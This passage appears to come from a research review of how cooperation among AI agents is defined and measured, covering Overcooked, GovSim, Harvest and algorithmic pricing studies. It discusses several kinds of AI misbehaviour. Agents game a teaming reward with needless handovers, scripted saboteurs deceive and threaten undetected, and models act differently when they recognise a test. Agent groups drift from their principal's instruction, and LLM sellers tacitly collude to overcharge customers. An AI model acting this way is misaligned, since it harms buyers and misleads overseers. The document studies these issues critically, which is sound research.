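The cooks who make three soups each are doing a fair share, and if they agreed on this beforehand, they also have the joint intention that Norman required for cooperation. Yet they score the same as the team with an idle cook. Counting the onions and dishes that each cook handles would distinguish these two teams, but it would not distinguish a team whose handovers save a long walk from one whose handovers add a pointless step beside the pot. For that, a researcher would have to work out how long the job would have taken without the handovers.

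Biswas and colleagues chose this limit deliberately. They cite a classification of teamwork that includes *pooled* interdependence, where members contribute to a common result without interacting. They measure only *sequential* interdependence, where one member's work has to precede another's, and *reciprocal* interdependence, where members take turns on parts of a task, and leave the others for future work. A zero therefore means that the cooks passed each other nothing that ended up in a soup. In their abstract, Biswas and colleagues make the broader claim that the agents "fail to induce cooperation", which doesn't follow if a pair has divided the work sensibly.

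The two conditions for a constructive interdependence also exclude some useful help. If one cook lends another a knife and gets it back, the loan fails both conditions, because the knife returns in the same state and never becomes part of the meal. When a person steps aside so that a stubborn agent can pass, the whole team benefits, but the count stays at zero because no object is passed between them. Both kinds of help would qualify as coordination under Malone and Crowston's definition.

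The measure is still useful. It has a written definition, which the task score lacks, and it records a failure that matters to people, whatever it is called. Someone who keeps putting onions on the counter for a partner that never takes them is wasting time, and may reasonably conclude that the partner isn't paying attention.

People's own impressions could also serve as evidence. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed questionnaire scales for how cooperative a partner seems. Biswas and colleagues consider questionnaires too limited to reveal the quality of cooperation. But a questionnaire could establish whether a person who put down an onion wanted the agent to take it, which the action log can't.

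### Rewarding the handovers

Biswas and colleagues also added their measure to the reward:

modified reward = task reward + α × teaming reward

Biswas and colleagues retrained three of the four agents, FCP, MEP and HSP, for 5 million time steps, both with the teaming reward and with the task reward alone. The teaming reward is based on constructive interdependencies, and its weight, α, was 0.3. Constructive interdependencies rose throughout training with the teaming reward but hardly changed without it. The task score was about the same either way. Biswas and colleagues present the experiment as preliminary and conclude that the agents learned to cooperate without becoming worse at the task.

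The evidence is a set of training curves for these two quantities. Biswas and colleagues reported no check for needless handovers and no test of the retrained agents with people. An agent rewarded for constructive interdependencies will normally learn to produce more of them, so the rising curve shows that training worked, not that the agents became better partners. The curve has the same weakness as an AI Safety Gridworlds environment whose hidden performance function is identical to the visible reward.

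The unchanged task score is ambiguous too. Biswas and colleagues describe passing onions across Counter Circuit as more efficient than carrying them round. If the agents had learned to pass onions where it saves time, they should have delivered more soup, at least in that kitchen. If handovers increase while deliveries stay level, the agents may have replaced one good strategy with another, or they may have added handovers that achieve nothing but take little time.

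Under this definition, two cooks can't earn the bonus by passing one onion back and forth, because the onion moves in a loop, or by piling onions on a counter and leaving them there, because those onions never reach a soup. But the cooks who put every onion down beside the pot meet both conditions and would earn the full bonus for all 18 onions.

Whether a needless handover increases the team's total reward depends on α. Suppose each constructive interdependence adds one unit to the teaming reward. A team that delivers six soups in 400 steps earns 120 ÷ 400 = 0.3 points per step from the task. With α at 0.3, a needless handover also earns 0.3 points, so it increases the total only if it delays the team's deliveries by less than one step. That can happen when the receiver would otherwise be waiting by the pot. If α were 3, a needless handover would increase the total as long as the delay was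 less than ten steps. The small weight in the experiment may therefore have limited this kind of gaming, but a designer who raised it to get more cooperation would also increase the reward for needless handovers.

A researcher could check for gaming by replaying the retrained agents' games and calculating, for each handover, whether the giver could have finished the job sooner alone. If most handovers saved time, the agents would have learned something useful to a human partner.

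*NestRL* (2026) includes a simpler safeguard in its own version of Overcooked, where both cooks have to take part. All agents receive half a point when one of them interacts with an object, one point when a recipe advances and ten when a dish reaches the delivery square. Repeated interactions with the same object earn nothing more, so a cook can't collect points by repeatedly picking up and putting down one onion. It could still earn half a point from each new onion it touched without cooking any of them.

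## Cooperation stated in a prompt to language-model agents

A designer who builds agents from language models can put the word "cooperate" in the prompt, the text that instructs the model, instead of writing a reward for cooperation. Nobody has to turn the word into a number before the agents act, but the model has to interpret it, and a researcher still needs a score to report how well the agents cooperated.

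Suppose language models steer the two parcel robots, and the warehouse manager writes "cooperate with the other robot" in both prompts. Her meaning can get lost at several stages. She wants a robot that finishes early to help the other one, but the prompt doesn't include this. Robot A's model interprets "cooperate" as keeping out of the way, while robot B's interprets it as dividing the parcels equally. (Models that sell competing products might interpret it as agreeing on prices.) The manager then scores the robots by parcels per hour, which measures neither. And if the robots exchange messages all week, they may agree on a different rule and follow that instead.

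Small changes in wording can matter too. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list sensitivity to prompt wording among the ways language models are unreliable.

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language-model agents collaborate when each has only part of the information. In one task, five agents have to find a meeting time without revealing their full calendars. The benchmark reports the success rate, the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the agents' messages, and efficiency, which is the score per 1,000 tokens. On the easier calendars, DeepSeek-v3.2 agents with a memory aid succeeded 45 percent of the time and used 507 tokens, for an efficiency of 88.8. When they also had a set procedure for proposing and voting on times, they succeeded 74 percent of the time but used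 840 tokens, for an efficiency of 88.1. Using efficiency as the measure of collaboration would rank the second team slightly lower, although it succeeded far more often.

### A commons experiment without the word "cooperate"

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents, all running on the same language model, manage a shared resource in a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public and the agents talk. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock is permanently lost. A run lasts 12 months.

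The five agents can catch 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each, without shrinking the stock. If one agent takes 11, the lake has 49 tons left and grows back to only 98. The group must then limit its next catch to 48 tons to refill the lake. If all five share that two-ton loss equally, each gives up 0.4 tons. The greedy agent is still 0.6 tons ahead, but the group is one ton worse off.

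Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions so that they would not prime the agents for either cooperation or greed. The concept therefore enters through the scoring. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the criterion explicitly: a run counts as cooperation if the agents keep extracting the resource without depleting it. The main measures are:

- **Survival time**, the number of months the stock stays above 5 tons, and **survival rate**, the share of runs that last all 12 months.
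- **Gain**, the total that an agent collects. If all five take their sustainable share throughout, each gains 120.
- **Efficiency**, the group's total catch divided by 12 × 50 = 600 tons, with a ceiling of 100 percent.
- **Over-usage**, the percentage of individual catches that exceed the sustainable threshold.

Piatti and colleagues also report equality, using the Gini-based formula from Harvest. The table shows some of their 2024 results, averaged over the fishing game and its grazing and pollution versions.

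| Model | Survival rate | Months survived | Gain | Efficiency | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7% | 35.7% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 | 48.8% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 | 52.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 | 55.0% | 10.8% |

A group that empties the lake in the first month still has an efficiency of 16.7 percent (100 ÷ 600).

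Over-usage is harder to interpret. Llama-3-8B's agents used up the resource in a month in every run, yet their over-usage was slightly lower than that of Claude-3 Opus's agents. The published formula compares each agent's catch with the sustainable catch of the whole group, which is 50 tons from a full lake. At most one agent can take more than 50 of the 100 tons, so a five-agent run that ends after a month can't score above 20 percent, but Claude-3 Haiku's agents scored 35.7 percent. Using one agent's share of 10 tons as the threshold doesn't explain that score either, because Haiku's agents caught about 20 tons each and almost all of them would have exceeded it, so the reported numbers must come from some other rule.

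Survival is clearly defined, but it describes the lake more than the agents. Five agents that never fished would survive every run with no over-usage, and only their gain and efficiency would show that they caught nothing. Agents programmed to always take 10 tons each would get a perfect score on every measure without any conversation. That outcome fits Dafoe and colleagues' definition of cooperation as improving joint welfare, but it requires no sacrifice or joint intention. Piatti and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish agent has to limit its fishing if it cares about its own future catch.

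A low score doesn't necessarily indicate greed, either, because an agent that can't work out how much it can sustainably harvest may do as much damage as one that ignores that limit. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model on its own how much to harvest, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. In a linear regression, this accuracy explained 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models.

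The same problem affects their best-known remedy, which they call universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival time rose by four months. The sentence may have prompted moral reasoning, but it also supplied the threshold, which the agents would otherwise have had to calculate. Giving other agents the threshold without the word "everyone" would help distinguish the two explanations.

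### A "cooperative" team that lasted one month

Researchers still use GovSim. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for instance, studies self-governance in a GovSim commons. But the finding that all models often fail is out of date. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), teams of four GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini agents kept the resource going for all 12 rounds in every run.

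Kulshreshtha and colleagues studied what happens when one of the four is uncooperative. They defined six kinds of uncooperative behaviour: greedy exploitation, deception, threats, punishment, moving first to dictate terms, and panic buying. For each kind, a language model wrote several round-by-round plans for how much the agent should take and what it should say. Their system discarded plans that broke the rules or didn't fit the behaviour, and picked the one that scored best on payoff, persuasiveness, fidelity to the behaviour and difficulty of detection. It then revised the plan after every round.

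The uncooperative agent therefore had far more guidance than the word "defect". The experiment is good evidence of how badly well-planned sabotage can damage a group, but it doesn't measure how often language models defect without being told to. The table gives results for two of the six models, with the uncooperative rows averaged over all the behaviours.

| Model and team | Survival rate | Rounds survived | Gain | Inequality | Over-usage | System health |
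|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, cooperative | 100% | 12.0 | 120.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 100.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, one uncooperative | 20% | 6.0 | 55.1 | 0.2 | 17.4% | 23.2 |
| Mistral-7B, cooperative | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 0.05 | 43.0% | 64.0 |
| Mistral-7B, one uncooperative | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 0.19 | 80.0% | 40.0 |

The abstract's claim that cooperative agents maintained perfect stability holds only for the two GPT models. With the other four models, the "cooperative" teams survived in 0 to 80 percent of runs, and Mistral-7B's team used up the resource after a single round. In the table, "cooperative" means that no agent in the team had an uncooperative plan, whatever the team then did.

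System health, the last column, is the average of the other five measures, each divided by its maximum, with inequality and over-usage reversed so that higher is better. The published scores fit this description only if "maximum" means the larger of the *same model's* two values. Mistral-7B's cooperative team then gets full marks for survival time and gain, because the model's other team did no better, and scores (1 + 0 + 1 + 0.74 + 0.46) ÷ 5, or 64 percent. GPT-5-mini's team with a saboteur lasted six times as long but scored 23.2 percent. The score can show how much the saboteur harmed one model's team, but it can't be used to compare models.

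The choice of behaviours also depends on the definition of cooperation. Kulshreshtha and colleagues count punishment as uncooperative because the punisher harms others, even at a loss to itself. In their results it did the least damage, since the agent acted only when others overused the resource. Similar behaviour protected the resource in Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, where an envious agent kept the group from stripping the map by fining the greediest pickers.

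### Cooperators by instruction and by behaviour

Guo and colleagues used prompts to create the cooperators and defectors they needed to check that the games in OpenSocialJax were social dilemmas. All the agents were copies of GPT-6 Luna, in groups of five with zero to five cooperators. Each agent's score depended only on the apples it ate. The cooperators' prompt contained an extra instruction to care about the whole group and to be "willing to give up some of your own apples" if this let the others eat more. The defectors' instruction was to care only about their own score, although they were free to clean the river if they wanted.

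In the Harvest version, defectors earned more than cooperators no matter how many other agents cooperated, so both greed and fear were present. The Cleanup version had greed but no fear. Apples grow only if someone cleans, so a lone cooperator among defectors earned more than a defector in a group with no cooperators.

Unlike the word "cooperate" alone, the instruction is an explicit definition. It combines a willingness to sacrifice with concern for the group's total, but leaves out how evenly the agents share the apples. It also specifies a motive, while the payoff curves show what agents with that instruction earned, not how much they cleaned or held back. Leibo and colleagues' thresholds are instead based on what an agent does, regardless of its motive.

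In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues gave the agents no role and judged them by their behaviour. In Cleanup they calculated the effective number of cleaners, 1 ÷ Σᵢ sᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste the team cleared. If two agents do half the work each, the result is 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. If one does 80 percent and the other four do 5 percent each, the result is about 1.5. For nearly every model, this number fell from one trial to the next.

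The two ways of defining a cooperator can disagree about the same agent:

| Case | By prompt or condition | By behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| An agent told to help the group that never finds a working cleaning tool (invented) | Cooperator | Not a cooperator |
| A Mistral-7B team without a saboteur, which uses up the resource in one round | Cooperative | Not cooperative |
| A GovSim newcomer told to maximize its own profit, after the others have persuaded it to catch less | Defector | Cooperator |
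| A Claude Opus 5.5 agent that cleans the river with no role in its prompt | No label | Cooperator |

In another test, Piatti and colleagues added a selfish agent to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. In one run, however, the newcomer took a large catch at first and then cut back after discussions with the others.

Using prompts to create cooperators is reasonable if the question is what the instruction does. But a researcher who reports how "cooperators" fare should also check how many of them cooperated. Otherwise a low return could be due to cooperation itself, or to the model misunderstanding its role or failing to work out the game.

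Guo and colleagues' mixed teams show that behaviour doesn't always reveal motive. They put one Claude Opus 5.5 agent in a team with four other models. In Cleanup it did a growing share of the cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had among copies of itself. The agent may have been sacrificing its own score for the team, but it may also have had a selfish reason to clean, since there will be few apples for anyone if its teammates clean too little. In Harvest the same model gave up on restraint, and one of its notes reads, "Apples held back mostly go to others." In both games it was told in its prompt that only its own score counted, and both choices could be attempts to raise that score. Someone who called the model "a cooperator" because of Cleanup would wrongly expect it to show restraint in Harvest.

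### Changing the words but not the payoffs

If a model responds to the word "cooperate" more than to the game, renaming a move should change its choices even when the payoffs stay the same. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* questions many existing experiments because of this problem. It argues that the behaviour of current language-model agents depends heavily on context, and cites Lorè and Heydari's *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) on variations in framing unrelated to a game's structure.

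Some of the experiments above offer indirect evidence. The three versions of GovSim have mathematically equivalent resource dynamics, but models did better with fish than with grazing or pollution. Framing may explain the difference, but Piatti and colleagues suggest it arises because the fishing game involves only one quantity, while the others require agents to relate two, such as sheep and grass. In Hayler and colleagues' cat-and-dog game, GPT-5.2 almost stopped choosing the safe option once the prompt described its partner as an identical copy. The payoffs were the same, but the new information about its partner could justify a different choice.

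Neither comparison isolates the effect of a move's name. A cleaner test would use the parcel robots' Prisoner's Dilemma and keep every number fixed. In one version, the prompt would call delivering "cooperate" and staying idle "defect". In a second, the moves would be "J" and "K", and in a third, the first version's names would be swapped. Suppose a model delivers in 80 percent of games in the first version, 50 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third. A paper that used only the first version would report a cooperation rate of 80 percent, much of which came from the label. If the model delivers equally often in all three, the name makes no difference, at least in that game and with that prompt.

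### When agents settle on a meaning of their own

Even if every agent interprets the prompt well at first, the group can later move away from that interpretation. Before each action, a language model processes its context, which contains its instructions, recent messages and any notes. When agents talk, each agent's messages enter the others' contexts, and an agreement or summary can replace the original instruction.

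Suppose the warehouse manager asks three robots to share the deliveries fairly. They first agree to carry equal numbers of parcels. One robot is parked far away and slows the others down, so they decide that the nearest robot should take the next parcel. To save space, one of them summarizes the conversation as "nearest robot delivers". By Friday, the robot parked beside the depot is making nearly every trip, which follows the robots' agreement but isn't the fair split the manager asked for.

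Lazaridou and colleagues' speaker and listener also developed a private understanding, but training had changed their networks. With prompted agents, only the text changes, so inspecting the model's weights would not reveal the shift. It may also be unclear whose meaning the agents should return to. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that a single organization governs from those in which several organizations' agents interact. In the latter, two principals (the people or firms that the agents act for) may have meant different things by "fair" from the start.

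Conversation can also help agents find a workable meaning of cooperation. In GovSim, most discussions among the more successful models led to a catch limit at or below the sustainable one, and overuse rose by 22 percent when the agents couldn't talk. GPT-4-turbo's agents tended to argue for limits below the sustainable share. Piatti and colleagues had described the task as using the resource well, not just preserving it, so these agents may have persuaded each other to adopt a more cautious goal. Any such change was mild, and the evidence for it is a reading of the dialogues, not a measurement of how the goal changed.

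Guo and colleagues recorded a clearer change over time. After the first trial of Harvest, an agent in the all-Opus team wrote itself a rule never to take the last three apples of a patch. From the third trial on, almost all the Opus agents concluded that saving apples was pointless because others would take them. The orchard lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later ones. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, and only their notes and records of earlier trials carried over. But these agents couldn't send messages, and their prompt had always told them to collect points for themselves, so the meaning of the task stayed the same even as they changed their strategy in response to each other.

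*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much larger effects and distinguishes three kinds of drift. In *semantic drift*, agents' outputs move away from the task's original intent. (Lazaridou and colleagues use the same term for words that no longer match a picture.) *Coordination drift* is a breakdown in how agents reach agreement or divide work, and *behavioural drift* is the appearance of strategies that were absent at the start. Rath reports that task success falls from 87.3 percent in stable systems to 50.6 percent in drifting ones, and that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions.

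These numbers all come from a simulation, not from observing agents at work. Rath generated 847 workflows by modelling the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude agents, and synthetically labelled the outcomes as correct or incorrect. The results therefore follow from the simulation's assumptions, and the small p-values don't make those assumptions more likely to be true. The abstract and table captions mention simulation, but the discussion of limitations refers to data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for records of real systems.

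Rath's proposed Agent Stability Index also has a problem that better data wouldn't solve. It combines 12 indicators and compares an agent's behaviour with its first 20 interactions, so a team that misunderstands "fair" from the first message and never corrects itself would look perfectly stable. One indicator is how often the agents reach a unanimous or large-majority decision. If the three warehouse robots all came to accept "nearest robot delivers", their agreement would raise that part of the index, although other parts might reflect the change.

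Reid and colleagues list, as one concern about systems of many agents, that their communication may drift until people can't read it, and they acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how such systems fail. The idea that agents jointly change the meaning of a task is, for now, a plausible conjecture supported by a few suggestive observations. A direct test would run real agents on a long task and periodically give the decision they face to a fresh copy of the model that has seen only the original prompt. If the group's choices increasingly differ from the fresh copy's, and the person who set the task prefers the copy's, the group has moved away from the instruction. Comparing the group with a second set of agents that can't exchange messages would show whether communication caused the shift.

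### Is another Prisoner's Dilemma worth running?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI agents, doubts that researchers will learn much about how advanced agents will behave from more experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma or the tragedy of the commons. Cecilia Elena Tilli makes its case in four parts.

Simple games leave out much of what matters in real interactions, but in complicated games it is hard to tell whether an agent is uncooperative or just reasoning badly. Framing can influence choices, and the models' training data probably included discussions of the classic games. Current agents are not very strategic, so they may "cooperate" without recognizing that they could gain by defecting, which would give false reassurance. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

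Tilli instead proposes studying the properties that lead to cooperation. She lists 27, in five groups, including altruism, trustworthiness, a tendency to follow norms, and the ability to model other agents. Researchers would investigate how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and separately, to what extent a given agent has it. By testing one property in many situations, they could more easily rule out the effects of wording and general reasoning ability.

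The GovSim results support the worry about competence, although the error there was in the opposite direction, since poor arithmetic looked like greed. The claim that agents are not strategic now looks weaker. Opus 5.5's notes in Harvest contain an explicit argument for abandoning restraint, roughly the one a game theorist would give. The concern about models recognizing tests probably grows as they improve, and a neat table of payoffs does nothing to hide that it is a test.

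There is still a good case for simple games. A researcher who wants to know whether the word "cooperate" changes a model's choices needs to hold everything else fixed, and the Prisoner's Dilemma comes about as close to that as possible. If the results are sensitive to framing, researchers can run the game under many framings rather than abandon it. Piatti and colleagues similarly argue that their simple scenarios allow a more systematic study of what produces cooperation. Such tests are also inexpensive enough to repeat on every new model. Their results support narrow claims, such as "this model delivered in 80 percent of games with this prompt", and most problems arise when a paper shortens such a claim to "the model is cooperative".

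Tilli accepts part of this. She thinks simulations can test whether agents with particular properties produce the outcomes researchers predicted, but she objects to making them the basis for evaluating agents. The two approaches may be hard to separate in practice, because each property on her list needs its own definition and test. She describes altruism as how likely an agent is to benefit others at a material cost to itself. To measure that, a researcher has to offer the agent a choice with a known cost to itself and a known benefit to someone else. If two agents face that choice at the same time, and the benefit is larger than the cost, they are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

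## Cooperation that harms those outside the group

In the parcel robots' Prisoner's Dilemma, people waiting for parcels gain when both robots cooperate. In some other games with the same structure, cooperation harms people outside the game. For example, two shops that sell similar products can each earn more by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does than if both do. Keeping prices high therefore counts as cooperation and undercutting as defection, but customers do best when the shops defect.

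Economists call this kind of restraint collusion. A score calculated only from the agents' own payoffs doesn't distinguish collusion from other kinds of cooperation, because customers affect the score only through what they pay. Group efficiency in Harvest had the same limitation, but this did no harm because nobody outside the group was buying the apples.

### How two pricing algorithms learned to collude

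*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies two pricing algorithms in a simulated market. Each algorithm sets the price of one firm's product. Each customer buys one of the two products or neither, and a lower price attracts more customers, though never all of them. In every period, the algorithms simultaneously choose from 15 prices. These range from just below the *competitive price*, at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing only its own price, to just above the *monopoly price*, which maximizes the firms' combined profit.

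The algorithms use Q-learning. Each one keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price in every situation. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After each period, the algorithm updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

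The learning rate α sets how much the latest result counts, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 500, the profit is 28 and the best estimate in the next situation is 520. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 500 + 0.15 × (28 + 0.95 × 520) = 503.3.

At first the algorithms choose prices at random, but over time they increasingly pick the price with the highest estimate. They exchange no messages, and nobody instructs them to collude. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters, and treated learning as complete once neither algorithm's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. By then, prices were nearly always above the competitive level.

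To find out why neither algorithm undercut the other, the researchers forced one to cut its price for one period and let the other respond as it had learned to. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. After a small cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them again, which fits punishment better than a simple drift back to a resting point.

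Calvano and colleagues describe this recovery as "a gradual return to cooperation". The strategy resembles the fines that protected the apples in Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest. In both cases, the threat of punishment sustains restraint that benefits the group. Collusion differs from benign cooperation in its effect on customers, so examining only the agents' strategies and payoffs doesn't distinguish the two.

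### What the profit gain leaves out

Calvano and colleagues report their results as a *profit gain*:

Δ = (π − π_N) ÷ (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the competitive profit and π_M is the monopoly profit. A score of 0 means the firms earn no more than under competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist who owned them all. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, the average gain ranged from 70 to 90 percent. In the setting studied most closely, it was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

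The formula suits its original purpose because costs were fixed in the baseline market, so any gain in profit had to come from prices. But a benchmark designer could easily use the same formula to score cooperation, with selfish play as 0 and the best joint result as 1.

Suppose two shops each earn 28, when they would earn 20 under competition and 30 as a monopoly. The profit gain is (28 − 20) ÷ (30 − 20) = 0.8, which looks like a high level of cooperation. This measure leaves out the buyers. Suppose each shop would sell 10 items at a markup of 2 over cost under competition, but now sells 7 at a markup of 4. Buyers pay 2 more for each of the 14 items they still buy, a loss of 28. They also go without 6 items that are worth more to them than the competitive price but less than the current one. If they lose an average of 1 on each of these, their total loss is 34.

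The shops could have earned the same profits without raising prices. Suppose they share a delivery van, which saves each of them 0.8 per item, and keep selling 10 items each at the old price. Each earns 10 × 2.8 = 28, so the score against the same benchmarks is again 0.8.

| | Both shops raise prices | The shops share a van |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per shop | 28 | 28 |
| Profit gain | 0.8 | 0.8 |
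| Change in the shops' combined profit | +16 | +16 |
| Change for buyers | −34 | 0 |
| Total change | −18 | +16 |

When the effects on buyers are included, the first case changes from a success to a net loss. No formula that uses only the two profits could show this, because the profits are the same in both cases.

### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learning algorithms with language models in a very similar market. Two GPT-4 agents each set one price per period for 300 periods. Each agent received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. The agents could not communicate, and they were instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no suggestion that they should collude.

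Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt. One repeated the importance of profit, while the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs each, both led to prices and profits above the competitive level. The profit-focused prompt led to higher prices than the other, and profits close to a monopolist's.

The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war, which may be one reason for their prices. To test whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set prices higher by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The effects are small, and the swap also deleted the rest of the agent's notes, but the deletion alone would not easily explain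 why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

A revised version from August 2026 reports a repeat of the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the profit gain was 4.90 ÷ 11.46 = 0.43. The average price was 1.79, about 71 percent of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. Profit alone would therefore understate how much prices had risen.

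The profit gain can be the same even when buyers' losses are very different. Some of the GPT-4 agents charged more than the monopoly price, which lowers their profits and costs buyers still more. Under the experiment's demand equation, two sellers earn roughly the same profit whether both charge about 1.63 or both charge 2.20, with a gain of about 0.53 in each case. By the standard formula for buyers' surplus with this kind of demand, buyers lose about 15 at the lower price and 55 at the higher one.

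Later experiments show how much the result depends on which agents are selling. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and varied the differences between them. They told a "patient" agent to maximize profit over a long period and a "myopic" one to focus on the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
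| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when sellers differed in patience or data, but not when they differed in model size, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers eventually helped buyers, though three sellers charged higher prices than two did. The collusion can fairly be called fragile, but most of these groups still kept prices noticeably above the competitive level.

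The way a company connects a model to the market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that set a price each period after reading the full price history kept prices high when they faced each other. Prices moved towards the competitive level with agents that read only summaries and issued a set of probabilities for choosing prices every 25 periods. A regulator who checked only the prompt and the model could miss this difference.

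These researchers also disagree about what to call the behaviour. Bichler and colleagues avoid "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which language models decided how much of several goods to sell. It reports that they "display cooperative behavior and divide up the market", conduct that the paper's title calls collusion.

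### Slow learning, simple markets and mistakes

The Q-learning algorithms took on average 850,000 periods to learn at the middle of the range of settings, which would be about eight years with one price change every five minutes. In their 2022 working paper *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel saw no immediate reason for alarm. The journal version argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective, and that the experiments commit competitors to using the same algorithm.

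Calvano and colleagues had accepted that the speed of learning was an open issue, but pointed out that profits began to rise well before learning was complete, and that firms could train algorithms in simulation first. They tested how well such training would transfer by pairing algorithms from different sessions, much like the cross-play tests in Hanabi. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, so most of what an algorithm had learned worked only with its original rival. The gain then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Language models answer the objection about speed better, since they reached high prices within 300 periods without any training on the market.

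The simplicity of the markets studied is a more lasting problem. When Calvano and colleagues varied costs, demand and the number of firms, the profit gain usually stayed above 55 percent. Collusion fell most when a firm entered and left at random, which made some price cuts profitable. But they changed these features one at a time, while a real market may combine all of them. Fish and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their market leaves out many complexities of real markets.

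The choice of algorithm can also reverse the result. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning methods, not including Q-learning, in their winner-takes-all market. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached the competitive region. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of more than 77 percent for Q-learning when the two products were perfect substitutes. Neither experiment therefore supports the general conclusion that algorithms collude.

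Evidence from real markets is limited. Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. This is consistent with the algorithms responding to each other, but it doesn't show what strategies they used. Keppo and colleagues think pricing by language models is still too new to have produced much public data.

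High prices can also result from a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues made this criticism of earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak, whose algorithms produced less than the competitive amount even when they had no memory and so could not punish anyone. In the 2020 experiments, profits were high at the start, when the algorithms were still choosing at random, because most available prices were above the competitive one. A researcher who used profit gain to measure cooperation would therefore have inferred cooperation before the agents had learned anything.

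Calvano and colleagues had several reasons to think that the later high prices were different. In the setting they studied most closely, each algorithm was playing a best response to the other in about half the sessions, and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2 percent. When the algorithms had no memory, or cared little about future profit, most of the gain disappeared. These findings and the results of the forced price cuts are good evidence of real collusion in that market. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues later responded to work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. They explain that the algorithms in that work differ from earlier ones in how they explore, which can be random or mechanical, and maintain that algorithms that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

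The evidence for language models is less direct. Fish and colleagues found that a seller tended to lower its price after its rival did, but the response was about a tenth of the rival's change with the first prompt and about a fiftieth with the second. Keppo and colleagues don't treat the mechanism as the main concern, because high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them. That harm is a good reason for a regulator to measure prices, but high prices don't show whether the agents cooperated, since sellers that had merely failed to learn could harm consumers just as much without responding to each other.

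### Who benefits and who authorised the goal

The agents in these experiments did more than their owners authorised, since each owner asked for long-run profit and none asked for a joint price. Fish and colleagues note that a cautious merchant might ask a language model whether it would collude and receive a reassuring answer, so several merchants acting in good faith could still overcharge their customers. Competition policy typically targets explicit agreements between firms, and there is none here. According to an American Antitrust Institute article (2025), there is no consensus on whether existing antitrust law can deal with such cases.

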